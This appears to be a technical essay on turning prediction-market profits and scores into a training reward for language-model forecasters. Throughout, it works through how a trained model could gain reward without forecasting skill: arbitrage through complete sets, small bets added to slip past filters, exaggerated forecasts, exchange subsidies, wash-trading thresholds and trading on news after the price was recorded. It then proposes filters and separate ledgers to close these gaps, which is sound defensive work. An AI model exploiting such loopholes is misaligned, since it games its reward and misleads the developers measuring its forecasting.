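An earlier version of the paper gives profits of $127 for the trained model and $92 for o1. It used a test set of about 3,300 questions, of which 3,132 appear in the trading results. The later version describes filters against leaked information, which may explain why its test set is smaller. The earlier version also used a different rule for selecting bets, counting only those where the gap between forecast and price was larger than the model's own calibration error. Its larger totals mainly reflect the larger number of questions.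 Averaged over all the questions in each test, profit was about 4 cents per question for the trained model and 3 cents for o1 in both versions.

The earlier version is only partly right to attribute its profit to better calibration. With one-contract bets, calibration can affect profit only by changing which side the model takes or whether it bets. Here it had a large effect on whether the models bet. The trained model's calibration error was 0.042 and o1's was 0.090, so o1 had to pass a stricter test before each bet. It placed 1,718 bets, while the trained model placed 2,193. Profit per bet was similar, at 5.4 cents for o1 and 5.8 cents for the trained model, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. At 5.4 cents each, the trained model's 475 additional bets would account for about $26 of its $35 lead.

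In the later comparison, both models bet on every question, which removes this advantage. The $13 lead in that comparison is less certain, though. In the earlier version, the 95% interval for the difference ran from $2 to $69. If bets in the smaller test set varied about as much, $13 is only a little more than one standard error.

The profit came mostly from questions priced near 50%. In the earlier version, when the market price gave the favoured side a 50% to 65% chance, the side the model bought won about 10 percentage points more often than its price implied. This advantage fell to 4 points between 65% and 80%, and disappeared above 80%. Traders may have known less about the events priced near 50%, which would have let a good forecaster beat the market price. But thin order books could produce the same pattern. If the bid and ask are 60 cents apart, the midpoint has to lie between 30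 and 70 cents, so the least reliable prices tend to be in the middle of the range.

The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't use the ask price. It requires only that a market had some trading volume, and it adds one cent to the price as a rough allowance for costs. If it started from the $0.37 midpoint in the order book for the $0.40 contract, it would charge $0.38, while an actual buyer would pay $0.40.

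### Replaying the whole order book

A developer can make paper trading more realistic by replaying the order book over time. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) does this for four Kalshi events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two football outcomes. The recordings contain about 379,000 order-book snapshots and 297,000 trades. An agent, either a language model or a simple program, starts with $1,000 per event and can check the market and place orders every five minutes.

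An agent can accept a price already on offer, as a taker, or leave its own offer in the book, as a maker. A maker's order joins the queue behind the contracts already waiting at that price, and it fills only when the recorded trades reach it. The instructions given to the language model describe the taker fee as

0.07 × price × (1 − price),

which is about 1.7 cents for a $0.40 contract. Makers pay a quarter of that.

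Arora and Malpani compared a small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, with two programs that don't forecast the events. One trades at random. The other uses Bollinger Bands, a charting rule that compares a price with its recent average. This program buys when the price falls two standard deviations below the average of the last 20 readings and sells or hedges when the price rises two standard deviations above it.

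| Trader | Contracts traded | Total profit | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |
| Random | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |

The random trader lost far less in total than the language model, but only because it traded less, and it lost slightly more per contract. The charting rule made almost all its money, $64.10, on the Bitcoin event, so its success may not last. Still, a reward based on these profits would have ranked the charting rule, which does not forecast events, above the language model, the only trader that could.

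This realism allows several kinds of profit that frozen prices exclude. An agent could bid $0.35 for the $0.40 contract, wait for someone to sell to it, and then offer the contract at $0.39. If both orders fill, it makes about 3.2 cents after maker fees without estimating the event's probability. It can also buy after a temporary fall in price and sell after the recovery, as the charting rule tries to do. The choice between a maker and a taker order also affects the reward, because maker fees are lower. The language model's instructions recommend maker orders and suggest placing offers inside the spread to earn part of it.

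Arora and Malpani acknowledge that the replay still differs from a live market because it leaves out delays in sending orders, the exchange's exact priority rules and the reactions of other traders. For example, a recorded trader doesn't withdraw an offer in response to an agent's buying. A developer who only wants to charge realistic fees can add them to the frozen ask without using the replay.

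### Stale quotes and missing depth

The recorded price may no longer be available when a real order arrives. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses an archive of Polymarket's order-book feed with 30.3 billion entries from 52 days. Price changes make up 99.2% of the entries, or more than 6,000 a second across the exchange. Prices on most contracts change much less often than on the busiest ones, but a quote on a live football match can easily disappear while a model is doing its research.

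*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) observes that many studies of language-model traders assume, without discussion, that orders fill completely at the last observed price. In the live Kalshi trial by Gu and colleagues, however, only 236 of 396 orders filled.

The missing fills are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose a trader sends ten orders to buy different contracts at $0.40. Before the orders arrive, good news raises the chance of five of the events to 60%, and bad news lowers the chance of the other five to 20%. Sellers withdraw the first five offers and leave the rest. On average, the paper trader gets all ten contracts and breaks even, while the live trader gets only the five bad ones and loses 20 cents on each.

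The paper result is fairer for a reward meant to measure forecasting, since the trader's forecasts were equally good in both cases. But this is true only if the information cutoff matches the time of the snapshot. If the model can read the good news and still buy at the old price, it earns 20 cents per contract from the delay. The archive of Polymarket's feed also records each update after a delay, so the developer needs to know whether a snapshot's timestamp gives the time of the update or the time it was recorded.

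Market depth matters little when the bet is one contract, but with larger bets, a simulation that ignores depth can buy contracts that nobody was selling. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) tested trading programs written by a language model on Polymarket data from June to August 2026. In one market, an order sixteen times as large bought only about five times as many contracts, 782 instead of 150. In another, an order four times as large still bought only 43.5 contracts, because no more were available in the simulation.

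The benchmark replayed some programs against recorded order books and others against an assumed supply of contracts. With the recorded books, about 26% of orders filled and the average return was about −3.5%. With the assumed supply, 96% to 98% of orders filled, and the returns were +0.6% and +0.8% for two ways of generating the programs. The researchers warn against comparing these results directly, because the two simulations covered different programs and lengths of time.

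Unlimited depth makes exaggeration especially profitable. Suppose the trading rule buys 2,000 × (p − q) contracts, and the thin order book from earlier offers 100 YES contracts at $0.40 and another 100 at $0.43. If the true chance is 50%, the rule tries to buy 200 contracts on an honest forecast and 1,200 on a forecast of 1.00. With unlimited depth at the frozen ask, the average profits are $20 and $120. If the program uses the recorded depth, both forecasts result in the same 200 contracts and an average profit of $17. Exaggeration then earns no more than honesty, but no less either, and it would earn more again in a deeper book.

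### Returns dominated by long shots

The $1 bets that Yang and colleagues simulated in Prophet Arena give cheap contracts a very large influence. If a contract's price q is fair, the variance of the return on such a bet is

(1 − q) ÷ q.

If a contract's price p equals the true probability that it pays $1, the profit on a one-dollar stake has variance (1 − p)/p. This variance is 1 for a $0.50 contract and 49 for a $0.02 contract. In a test that stakes one dollar on each of 90 contracts at $0.50 and ten at $0.02, the ten long shots would produce about 84% of the total variance. If the test bought one contract per question instead, they would produce less than 1%.

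Cheap contracts also magnify errors in the recorded price. A dollar buys 50 contracts at $0.02 but 33 at $0.03, so a one-cent error changes the payout by a third. At $0.50, the same error changes it by 2%.

Ranking possible bets by expected return also favors long shots. Before choosing its bets, Raven calculates each contract's expected return, p/q − 1, and adjusts it for the time until settlement. A forecast of 0.03 on a $0.02 contract gives an expected return of 50%, while a forecast of 0.60 on a $0.50 contract gives 20%. If both settle on the same day, the long shot ranks higher, although its forecast differs from the market price by only one percentage point.

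A few bets can determine the return even when the stakes follow a proper scoring rule. In 26 days of live trading, Gu and colleagues' agent turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The agent also adjusted its positions as forecasts and prices changed, so the trial doesn't show what the same forecasts would have earned if the agent had held its positions to settlement.

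## Removing arbitrage and riskless positions

A price snapshot keeps a model from profiting by speed or resale, but it doesn't prevent arbitrage. If the snapshot prices total less than a dollar, a model can profit without forecasting anything by buying complete sets, each made up of one YES contract on every outcome. Training would quickly reinforce this, because a complete set makes the same profit whatever happens, while even a well-judged bet sometimes loses money. Subtracting the average reward in a GRPO group doesn't remove the advantage, because some rollouts buy the sets and others don't.

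### Arbitrage in one market and across linked markets

Arbitrage is a combination of trades that makes money in every possible outcome. Within one market, it is possible when a set of contracts costs less than its guaranteed payout. A trader can buy YES and NO on the same question, or YES on every outcome, for a total of less than a dollar. She can also buy NO on every outcome. With three outcomes, exactly two of the NO contracts pay, so the three together are always worth $2. If they cost $0.68, $0.63 and $0.66, she pays $1.97 and makes 3 cents.

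Arbitrage across markets relies on a logical link between two questions. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, use the 2028 US presidential election as an example. One contract pays if a Republican wins and another if J.D. Vance wins. A Vance victory would also be a Republican victory, so the Vance contract should never cost more than the Republican one. Suppose traders nevertheless offer YES on a Republican at $0.48 and NO on Vance at $0.49.

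| Winner | Republican YES pays | Vance NO pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Another Republican | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Anyone else | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The pair costs $0.97 and pays at least $1. Its profit is 3 cents in two cases and $1.03 in the other, so it isn't strictly a riskless position, and a program that looks only for constant payouts would miss it.

### How much arbitrage traders collect

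*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of arbitrage in Polymarket markets that resolved between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could follow what each account bought. They grouped each account's trades made within about an hour, counted the matching contracts it had collected, and compared the guaranteed payout with the cost. They estimated the total profit at $39.6 million.

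| Contracts combined | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes of one market | $29.0 million |
| Different markets with a logical link | $0.1 million |

Some of the money counted as arbitrage probably came from ordinary bets. Suppose an account buys YES at $0.40, news raises the price, and twenty minutes later the account buys NO at $0.50. The method counts the 10 cents as arbitrage, although the account took a risk between the two purchases. The researchers also counted positions that left out unlikely outcomes, and filled in an estimated price for the missing contracts. But a trader who holds every outcome except one with a 2% chance can still lose the whole stake.

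Gebele and colleagues count only trades they can link to a specific way of collecting the money. The account must have either converted a group of NO contracts through Polymarket within about ten seconds of acquiring them or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. They find $1.12 million in all the data they analysed. In the twelve months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, they find $291,424, which is about 1% of the $29.0 million in the second row of the table.

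They leave out the first row because Polymarket's YES and NO prices are two views of one order book. When they compared the two views over a week in May 2026, they found only 20 mismatches in 308 million messages, which they attribute to errors in the data feed. Their rules miss anyone who assembles a set slowly, so $291,424 is probably too low, but it is a better estimate of riskless profit than a figure that includes bets hedged within the hour.

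Order-book data also suggest that the opportunities are small. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded the books for 173 basketball games. In 3,042 markets, they found seven usable cases of arbitrage within a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. They also found 290 cases between contracts on the winner and contracts on the winning margin, which have the same logical structure as the Vance example. No pair paid out on both contracts, and spending up to $100 on each pair would have made only $560 in total. In 77% of these cases, there weren't enough contracts on offer to spend the full $100.

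Paper trading can contain far more arbitrage than traders could ever collect, because nobody competes for a frozen price and a badly made snapshot can contain false mispricings. When Saguillo and colleagues searched for opportunities rather than completed trades, they used average trade prices, carried each one forward for up to two and a half hours, and then set it to zero. On these prices, 7,051 of 17,218 yes/no questions had at least one moment when YES and NO together looked too cheap. The later order-book comparison makes it doubtful that many of these pairs were for sale. A developer can avoid most such errors by recording all the order books for an event at the same instant and charging the ask price.

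### Removing complete sets

Some real arbitrage will remain even in a careful snapshot. Gebele and colleagues examined the length of 624 arbitrage episodes and found that 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

If a filter rejects only portfolios that cannot lose money, a model can get around it by adding a small bet. Suppose contracts on outcomes A, B and C cost $0.30, $0.35 and $0.30. A model buys 100 contracts on each outcome for $95, which will pay $100 in total, and then buys 20 more on A for $6.

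| | A occurs | B occurs | C occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts held | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit on the whole portfolio | +$19 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Profit after removing 100 complete sets | +$14 | −$6 | −$6 |

The whole portfolio can lose a dollar, so it passes the filter. But if A has a 30% chance, the portfolio's expected profit is $5, all of it from the complete sets, because the 20 extra contracts break even on average.

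The developer should therefore remove the complete sets first and reward only what is left. The number of complete sets equals the smallest number of YES contracts held on any outcome, which is 100 here. Gebele and colleagues use the same rule to measure arbitrage. Before counting, the developer should convert NO contracts into YES contracts. A NO contract on A pays if B or C occurs, so it is equivalent to one YES contract on B plus one on C. One NO contract on each outcome therefore converts to two YES contracts on each, or two complete sets.

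If the last 20 of the 120 contracts on A cost $0.34 each instead of $0.30, the developer also needs a rule for dividing the cost between the sets and the remaining bet. Gebele and colleagues assign the earliest purchases to the sets first, which would leave a bet that cost $6.80. Using the average price of all 120 contracts would leave one that cost $6.13. The average is safer for a training reward because the model can't improve its result by changing the order in which it buys.

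### Linked markets and linear programming

The two contracts in the Vance example belong to different markets, so counting complete sets doesn't work. The developer instead has to list the possible joint outcomes, write down what each contract pays in each one, and search for the part of the portfolio with the largest guaranteed profit. The developer can do this search with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums.

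Suppose the model holds 130 Republican YES contracts and 100 Vance NO contracts. Let r and v be the numbers of each that the filter sets aside, and g the payout that they guarantee. The program maximises

g − 0.48r − 0.49v

under these limits:

- r ≥ g, so that the contracts pay at least g if Vance wins;
- r + v ≥ g, for a win by another Republican;
- v ≥ g, for a win by anyone else;
- r is between 0 and 130, and v between 0 and 100.

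The answer is 100 of each contract, which together cost $97 and guarantee $100. The same method works for complete sets within one market, where it gives the $5 from the previous example.

Once the developer has identified the riskless $3, they can either subtract it from the profit or remove all 100 pairs from the portfolio. The two corrections give different results if another Republican wins.

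| Winner | Whole portfolio | After subtracting $3 | After removing 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | +$18.60 | +$15.60 | +$15.60 |
| Another Republican | +$118.60 | +$115.60 | +$15.60 |
| Anyone else | −$11.40 | −$14.40 | −$14.40 |

Subtracting $3 leaves a possible $100 bonus in the reward. If another Republican has a 10% chance, the bonus is worth $10 on average, and the model can collect it just by detecting that the two prices conflict. Removing the pairs also removes the bonus, but it may remove a well-founded bet too.

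Listing joint outcomes is easy for two contracts but soon becomes impossible as contracts are added. Twenty unrelated yes/no questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, joint outcomes. A 64-team knockout tournament has 63 games and therefore 2⁶³ possible results, more than nine quintillion.

*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) deals with a tournament of this size, the 2010 American college basketball championship. It describes the possible results with rules instead of listing them. For example, Duke and Cornell would meet in the fifth round if both got that far, so at most one could win five or more games. If separate markets put the chance of five or more wins at 60% for Duke and 50% for Cornell, buying NO on both costs $0.90 and pays at least $1. An integer programming solver then searches for results that obey all the rules.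 Integer programming is linear programming with some quantities restricted to whole numbers.

In the worst case, no known method can do this quickly. Kroer and colleagues expected typical cases to be easier, and tested their approach on about 88,000 trades in 5,000 contracts. The full calculation was sometimes too slow, but the program could always quickly determine which contracts the finished games had already decided.

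A method that needs less computation drops the whole-number restriction and checks the rules directly against the prices, but it can miss arbitrage. Suppose the rules are that A and B can't both win, nor can A and C, nor B and C. Prices of $0.50 each satisfy every rule, since no pair adds up to more than $1. But at most one of the three can win, so at least two of the NO contracts must pay $1. Buying all three NO contracts costs $1.50 and returns at least $2.

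Removing arbitrage between markets first requires finding which ones are logically linked. Saguillo and colleagues had 305 markets on the 2024 US elections, or 46,360 pairs. A language model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers read those and kept 13. Many of the rejected pairs were related but not logically linked, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. Checking groups of three would have meant checking about 4.7 million combinations.

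A developer who controls the training environment can avoid most of this work by letting each rollout bet on only one event. The model can't then combine contracts from different events, and the list of outcomes stays short.

### Incoherent prices in the score gap

A developer who scores stated probabilities has no portfolio to filter, but a model can still earn a reward from inconsistent market prices. If the prices of an event's three possible outcomes total $0.95 and the model divides each by 0.95, its log score beats the market's by −ln 0.95, or 0.051, whichever outcome occurs. This advantage is half as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's deficit to the market in *Forecast-Dojo*, and it requires no knowledge of the event.

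Gu and colleagues show how their profit formula treats such a case. They choose a score that depends only on the total of the probabilities, using G(**q**) = (q₁ + q₂ + … )². Let the prices total Q, which is less than 1, while the forecast totals 1. The matching bet is then 2(1 − Q) complete sets. Each set costs Q and pays $1, so the profit is

2(1 − Q) × (1 − Q) = 2(1 − Q)²

for certain. Half of it is score gap and half is divergence. With Q at 0.95, the bettor buys a tenth of a set and makes half a cent. The score gap is normally the part of profit that reflects accuracy, yet here it is positive for a forecaster who knows only that probabilities add up to 1.

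The ordinary Brier score gives a smaller reward for the same correction. If the forecaster spreads the missing 5 cents evenly over K outcomes, the matching bet makes a certain profit of 2(1 − Q)²/K, and each term again contributes half. With three outcomes, the guaranteed score gap is about 0.0008. Normalising the prices before scoring, as described earlier, removes this gap.

Linked questions need a more general correction. Kroer and colleagues call prices coherent if some set of probabilities for the joint outcomes could produce them. Coherent prices therefore make a Republican victory at least as likely as a Vance victory. The prices in the example are incoherent because the Republican price is $0.48, while the NO price on Vance implies 0.51 for him. The nearest coherent pair is 0.495 for both. A model that answers 0.495 to both questions improves their summed Brier score by at least 0.00045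 whoever wins. Kroer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for automated market makers, that the largest guaranteed profit equals the divergence between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones.

The developer can move the market's prices to the nearest coherent ones before calculating the score gap. The market's score cancels within a GRPO group, so this adjustment mainly makes the comparison between model and market fairer.

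### Gains that escape the filters

A contract at $0.98 is not riskless, because the buyer can lose 98 cents, so neither filter removes it. Suppose its true chance is 99.5%. In the formula that Gebele and Matthes use for settlement delays, the missing 2 cents have two parts:

1 − price = chance of losing + chance of winning × (1 − D),

where D is today's value of a certain dollar at settlement. Here the chance of losing accounts for half a cent and the delay for 1.5 cents. A model that buys such contracts earns the 1.5 cents on average for waiting. In 100 independent purchases, it has a 61% chance of never losing, and its record would then look like perfect foresight.

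Sometimes the event is already over and only formal settlement remains. Gebele and Matthes point out that the buyer still risks a dispute or a platform failure, but neither has much to do with forecasting the event. A developer could drop purchases above, say, $0.95 but keep bets against the same contracts, so the model could still earn a reward for spotting a favourite that traders had overrated. The problem is much smaller under the Brier score, since a forecast of 0.995 beats a price of $0.98 by only 0.0002 on average.

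Contracts on different exchanges are hard to match because similarly worded contracts can have different rules. In Gebele and Matthes's study of ten platforms, the matching program wrongly paired a Kalshi contract on New York's highest temperature with one from Polymarket, and the human annotator made the same mistake. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. Gebele and Matthes also found that equivalent contracts typically stayed 2% to 4% apart in price after trading costs, even when many people traded them.

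If YES on one exchange costs $0.45 and NO on the other costs $0.50, the pair usually pays $1. But if one station passes the threshold and the other doesn't, the pair pays $2 or nothing. A filter that treats the contracts as identical would remove this risk along with the gain, so a model that correctly forecast a difference between the stations would get no credit, while treating them as unrelated would leave a nearly safe profit in the reward.

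A model can also hedge over time. Suppose it buys YES at $0.40 on Monday and NO at $0.45 on Thursday, after good news. It now holds a complete set that cost $0.85. Removing the set would also erase the gain from Monday's forecast, which was a real bet when the model made it. The developer could match only contracts bought in the same snapshot, but the model could then delay half of an arbitrage until the next one. The developer can avoid both problems by allowing only one round of purchases per question and requiring the model to hold them to settlement.

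The filter also can't remove a link that its developer didn't think of. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and end date, which kept the search manageable. A team that wins a final must have won its semi-final, but those markets end on different days, so this search would not compare them. Training on profit strongly rewards a model for finding the links the filter misses, and the model may search more thoroughly than the developer did.

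### Discarding skill along with arbitrage

One reason to remove arbitrage from a market, according to Kroer and colleagues, is that its operator wants to attract traders who provide "information rather than computation". But checking whether one's probabilities are consistent is part of forecasting, so a developer who made the same distinction could leave some forecasting skill unrewarded. In the basketball data, prices became more accurate when Kroer and colleagues' program enforced the logical links more fully, so a model that notices the links may well forecast better.

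The conflict between the Republican and Vance prices shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Suppose the true chances are 50% for a Republican and 40% for Vance. A model that estimates both correctly has good reason to buy both contracts, because Republican YES is worth $0.50 and costs $0.48, and Vance NO is worth $0.60 and costs $0.49. If it buys 100 of each, it makes $13 on average. A model that has noticed the conflict but has no opinion about the election buys the same 100 pairs and makes the same average profit.

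A filter that uses only the portfolio cannot distinguish these two models. Removing the pairs leaves both with nothing, and subtracting the guaranteed $3 leaves both with $10. But the first model states probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, while the second might state 0.495 for both questions. Measured against the true chances, the first has no error and the second has a summed squared error of about 0.009. A Brier reward therefore favours the model that worked out which price was wrong, while still giving the other a little credit for making its answers consistent.

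## Removing subsidies and speed gains

The arbitrage filters check only what contracts cost and what they pay. Exchanges also pay traders for posting offers, trading a lot and holding positions. A model can collect these payments and still pass the filters because its contracts carry real risk. The filters also can't detect a model that trades on news before the market price adjusts.

### Payments for posting, trading and holding

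Liquidity rewards pay traders for keeping offers in the order book. In the formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each order scores

((v − s) ÷ v)² × number of contracts,

apart from a multiplier. Here s is the order's distance from the midpoint and v is the largest distance that still qualifies. If v is three cents, an order one cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 per contract and an order two cents away scores 0.11. Polymarket adds up the scores on each side of the market and normally counts the smaller total, which favours traders who quote both sides. It samples the book once a minute and divides each day's reward pool according to the traders' shares of the total score.

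Suppose a model bids for 100 contracts at one cent below the midpoint and offers to sell 100 at one cent above it. Each side scores 44. If that is a tenth of all traders' combined scores and the pool is $50 a day, the model earns $5 a day, even if it has made no forecast of the event and nobody trades with it. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, due to run until 1 January 2027, also pays for unfilled orders and samples the order book once a second.

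Some rewards come from other users. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that a user accidentally put $70,000 into rewards for the market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, and that trading in that market surged. Better research on the event is very unlikely to explain the extra trades.

Maker rebates pay only when somebody accepts the trader's offer. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, which applied until 20 November 2026, the buyer or seller who accepted an offer on a political market paid a fee of

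0.04 × contracts × price × (1 − price),

and a quarter of the fees went back to the makers. A sale of 200 contracts at $0.40 therefore produced a fee of $1.92 and a rebate of 48 cents. Under the newer rules in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*, the maker's share depends on recent volume, and standard rebates start at $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days. A model that sells at a fair price breaks even on the contract and keeps the rebate.

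Holding rewards are interest on open positions. Polymarket samples each account once an hour and values its YES and NO contracts at their midpoints. The announced rate was 4% a year and later fell to 3.25%. Because both sides qualify, a model could hold 10,000 YES and 10,000 NO contracts on the 2028 presidential election, worth about $10,000 whoever wins, and collect $325 a year. Excluding these complete sets from its portfolio would still leave the interest in its account.

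Volume rewards pay participants for trading itself. Kalshi's *Volume Incentive Program*, with a stated end date of 1 September 2026, gave members more cashback the more they traded. Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes a weekly pool of up to $250,000 for sports contracts, which participants share in proportion to the money they spend through standing orders. Suppose a model spends $10,000 this way in a week when participants spend $5 million in total. Its share of a full pool is $500, or 5% of its outlay, so it can make money on contracts that are worth 3% less than it paid.

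### Wash trading and reward tiers

A trader can create volume without taking a risk by wash trading, which means buying from an account she also controls or from a partner. This is profitable when the rewards exceed the fees.

Polymarket's rebates for takers show the calculation. The exchange counts a taker's "weighted volume" over 30 days as

money spent × (1 − price) × category weight,

where the weight for politics is 1.3, and bonus multipliers sometimes apply. At $0.40, 1,000 political contracts count as $312. Polymarket's *Taker Rebate Program* listed these tiers in August 2026:

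| 30-day weighted volume | Share of fees returned | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3% | $10 |
| $20,000 | 8% | $50 |
| $200,000 | 18% | $250 |
| $1,000,000 | 32% | $1,500 |
| $4,000,000 | 44% | $7,500 |
| $10,000,000 | 50% | $25,000 |

Weighted volume and fees both grow with price × (1 − price), so under the fee rates in force until 20 November, each dollar of fees on political contracts corresponded to $32.50 of weighted volume at any price. A trader with $9.9 million of weighted volume needed another $100,000 to reach the top tier, which cost $3,077 in fees before rebates. Her bonus was $25,000. If she bought at $0.50 and paid half a cent above fair value, the spread cost her about another $1,540. After these costs, she gained about $20,000 on average without needing a view on any event.

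Wash trading would have let her avoid the spread and the risk, but going from zero to the top tier would still have lost money. Even if a partner account collected the 25% maker rebate, doing so on political contracts would have cost about $115,000 in fees after rebates and earned $34,310 in bonuses. The incentive is strongest just below a threshold.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission raised this problem in an August 2026 letter to exchanges. InGame reports that the regulator warned that steep tiers and threshold bonuses can encourage improper trading. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), its staff recommend checking for wash trading and pre-arranged trades that exploit thresholds and rebates. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* notes that the letter is staff guidance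 under existing law rather than a new rule.

Exchanges try to prevent trades made only to collect rewards. Polymarket's *Taker Rebates* reserves the right to cancel rewards for wash trading and self-matching. Polymarket US limits the volume that counts from any one counterparty to 10% of a participant's total, so two accounts that trade only with each other lose credit for nine-tenths of their volume. They could avoid the limit by spreading their trades across enough other accounts. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program*, which covers bets that combine several events, excludes trades between two participants in the programme.

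A developer can't rely on these rules to keep subsidies out of a training reward. The rules target fake trades, and a trader who posts offers or holds contracts to collect a subsidy is doing what the exchanges want.

### A separate ledger for subsidies

In paper trading, the developer can leave the subsidies out of the simulation. For a live account, the developer needs to keep two ledgers. The first contains the cost of the contracts and their payout at settlement, and the reward is calculated from this ledger alone. The second contains every payment that doesn't depend on the outcome.

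Suppose a model buys 1,000 YES contracts at $0.40 in each of ten political markets on the same day and holds them for 90 days. The markets qualify for holding rewards at 3.25%, and prices stay near $0.40 until settlement. Four of the ten events happen. The model also posts the two-sided quotes from the earlier example for 30 days, and nobody accepts them. The fees and bonus follow the rules in force before 20 November.

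| Entry | Outcome ledger | Subsidy and fee ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10,000 contracts | −$4,000 | |
| Payout on 4,000 contracts | +$4,000 | |
| Taker fees | | −$96 |
| Liquidity rewards, 30 days at $5 | | +$150 |
| Holding rewards | | +$32 |
| Bonus for the first tier | | +$10 |
| Total | $0 | +$96 |

The account has grown by $96, but the reward is zero, which is right because the model's contracts paid off exactly as often as their prices implied.

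Fees are in the second ledger because they don't depend on the outcome either. A developer who wants to know whether the forecasts could have made money after costs can move the fees to the first ledger, but should charge the full amount before rebates. Otherwise, a top-tier model would pay $48 on these trades instead of $96 and look like a better forecaster.

The exchanges provide most of the records needed to remove subsidies. Polymarket reports maker rebates by day and market, and liquidity rewards by day, with the sponsored part available separately. Kalshi members can see paid rewards in their account history, according to Kalshi's *Where to Find Rewards and Incentive Info*. The developer should use these records instead of inferring profit from changes in the account balance, because payments can arrive later than the trades that earned them. Polymarket US, for example, pays on the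 Monday after each incentive week.

### Spread income and subsidised losses

The outcome ledger still includes income from the spread. Suppose the true probability for the $0.40 contract is its midpoint, $0.37. A model that posts a bid at $0.35 and waits for a seller makes two cents on average at settlement. Its profit depends on the outcome, but the average gain comes from waiting to buy below the midpoint. Feil and Nendel's theoretical market maker also earns its expected profit by choosing where to place its quotes, and it treats the market price as the true probability throughout.

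The developer can separate this income by comparing each purchase with the midpoint at that moment:

payout − price paid = (payout − midpoint) + (midpoint − price paid).

The first term enters the reward and the second goes into the other ledger. The second term is +2 cents for the bid at $0.35 and −3 cents for a model that buys immediately at $0.40. The split is imperfect because people sometimes sell after seeing bad news. If the event's chance is only 36% whenever a seller accepts the bid, the first term averages −1 cent, and a model with no opinion appears to forecast badly.

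Subsidies can also lead a good forecaster to make trades that look bad in the outcome ledger. The model that spent $10,000 on Polymarket US may have correctly estimated that its contracts were 3% too expensive. The trade would still have been sensible, because the expected loss of $300 at settlement was smaller than the $500 expected from the pool. The outcome ledger records an average loss of $300 for a correct forecast. In training, the model would learn to avoid such trades because only the outcome ledger affects its reward. In a test of an agent told to maximise total profit, the loss would be misleading. Scoring the agent's stated probability, which would have been 0.388 for a contract priced at $0.40, solves the problem.

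Subsidies paid to other traders also affect the result. A market maker who earns $5 a day in liquidity rewards may offer contracts at $0.40 that she would otherwise sell at $0.41. A model that buys one gains a cent from her subsidy, and neither ledger records this gain. Even a simulation without subsidies uses prices that subsidised traders posted.

A reward based on a single account can also be inflated if several models trade in the same live market, because one model can sell contracts to another for less than they are worth. In a market with a bid of $0.10 and an ask of $0.70, one account can sell to another at $0.11 because no one else is bidding that much. If the contract is worth $0.40, the buyer gains 29 cents on average and the seller loses the same amount. The buyer's outcome ledger shows a large profit, so the developer has to add up the ledgers of all the accounts that could be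 cooperating.

### A forecast made after the news

A model can gain from speed without a subsidy or even a trade. Suppose a developer records a market price of $0.40 at 12:00. At 12:05, a news agency publishes a report that raises the event's true chance to 60%. At 12:10, a model reads the report and forecasts 0.60. The market price reaches $0.50 by 12:10 and $0.60 by 12:40, and no other news arrives in the meantime. The price later moves to either $0.90 or $0.15 before the market closes, and the expected price after that move is $0.60.

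The table gives the average Brier score gap for three forecasts against each price. The forecaster who says 0.70 has overreacted to the report, and the one who says 0.40 hasn't seen it.

| Comparison price | Says 0.60 | Says 0.70 | Says 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00, $0.40 | +0.040 | +0.030 | 0 |
| 12:10, $0.50 | +0.010 | 0 | −0.030 |
| 12:40, $0.60 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| Close, $0.90 or $0.15 | −0.135 | −0.145 | −0.175 |

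Against the 12:00 price, even the forecaster who misjudged the report looks clearly better than the market.

The problem is that the price is ten minutes older than the forecast. An information cutoff at 12:10 wouldn't prevent this, because the model hasn't seen anything from after its own forecast.

When a whole GRPO group shares a comparison price, the price cancels out, as shown earlier, so its timing doesn't affect training on the score gap. But all rollouts also need the same news cutoff, even under a plain Brier reward. If one rollout finishes at 12:04 and answers 0.40, while another searches until 12:10, finds a report published in the meantime, and answers 0.60, the slower rollout scores 0.04 better on average against any price. Training then reinforces its longer search, although its only advantage was access to the new report.

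### Matching the price to the news

The most direct remedy is to take the news and the price from the same time. In an archive, the developer can cut both off at 12:00. In a live test, the developer can record the price when the model's last search returns. PredictionMarketBench, Arora and Malpani's order-book replay, puts market records and the agent's actions on a single clock. This also lets an agent look up weather data as it stood at that point in the replay. But the replay leaves out order delays, so an agent can still take an old offer.

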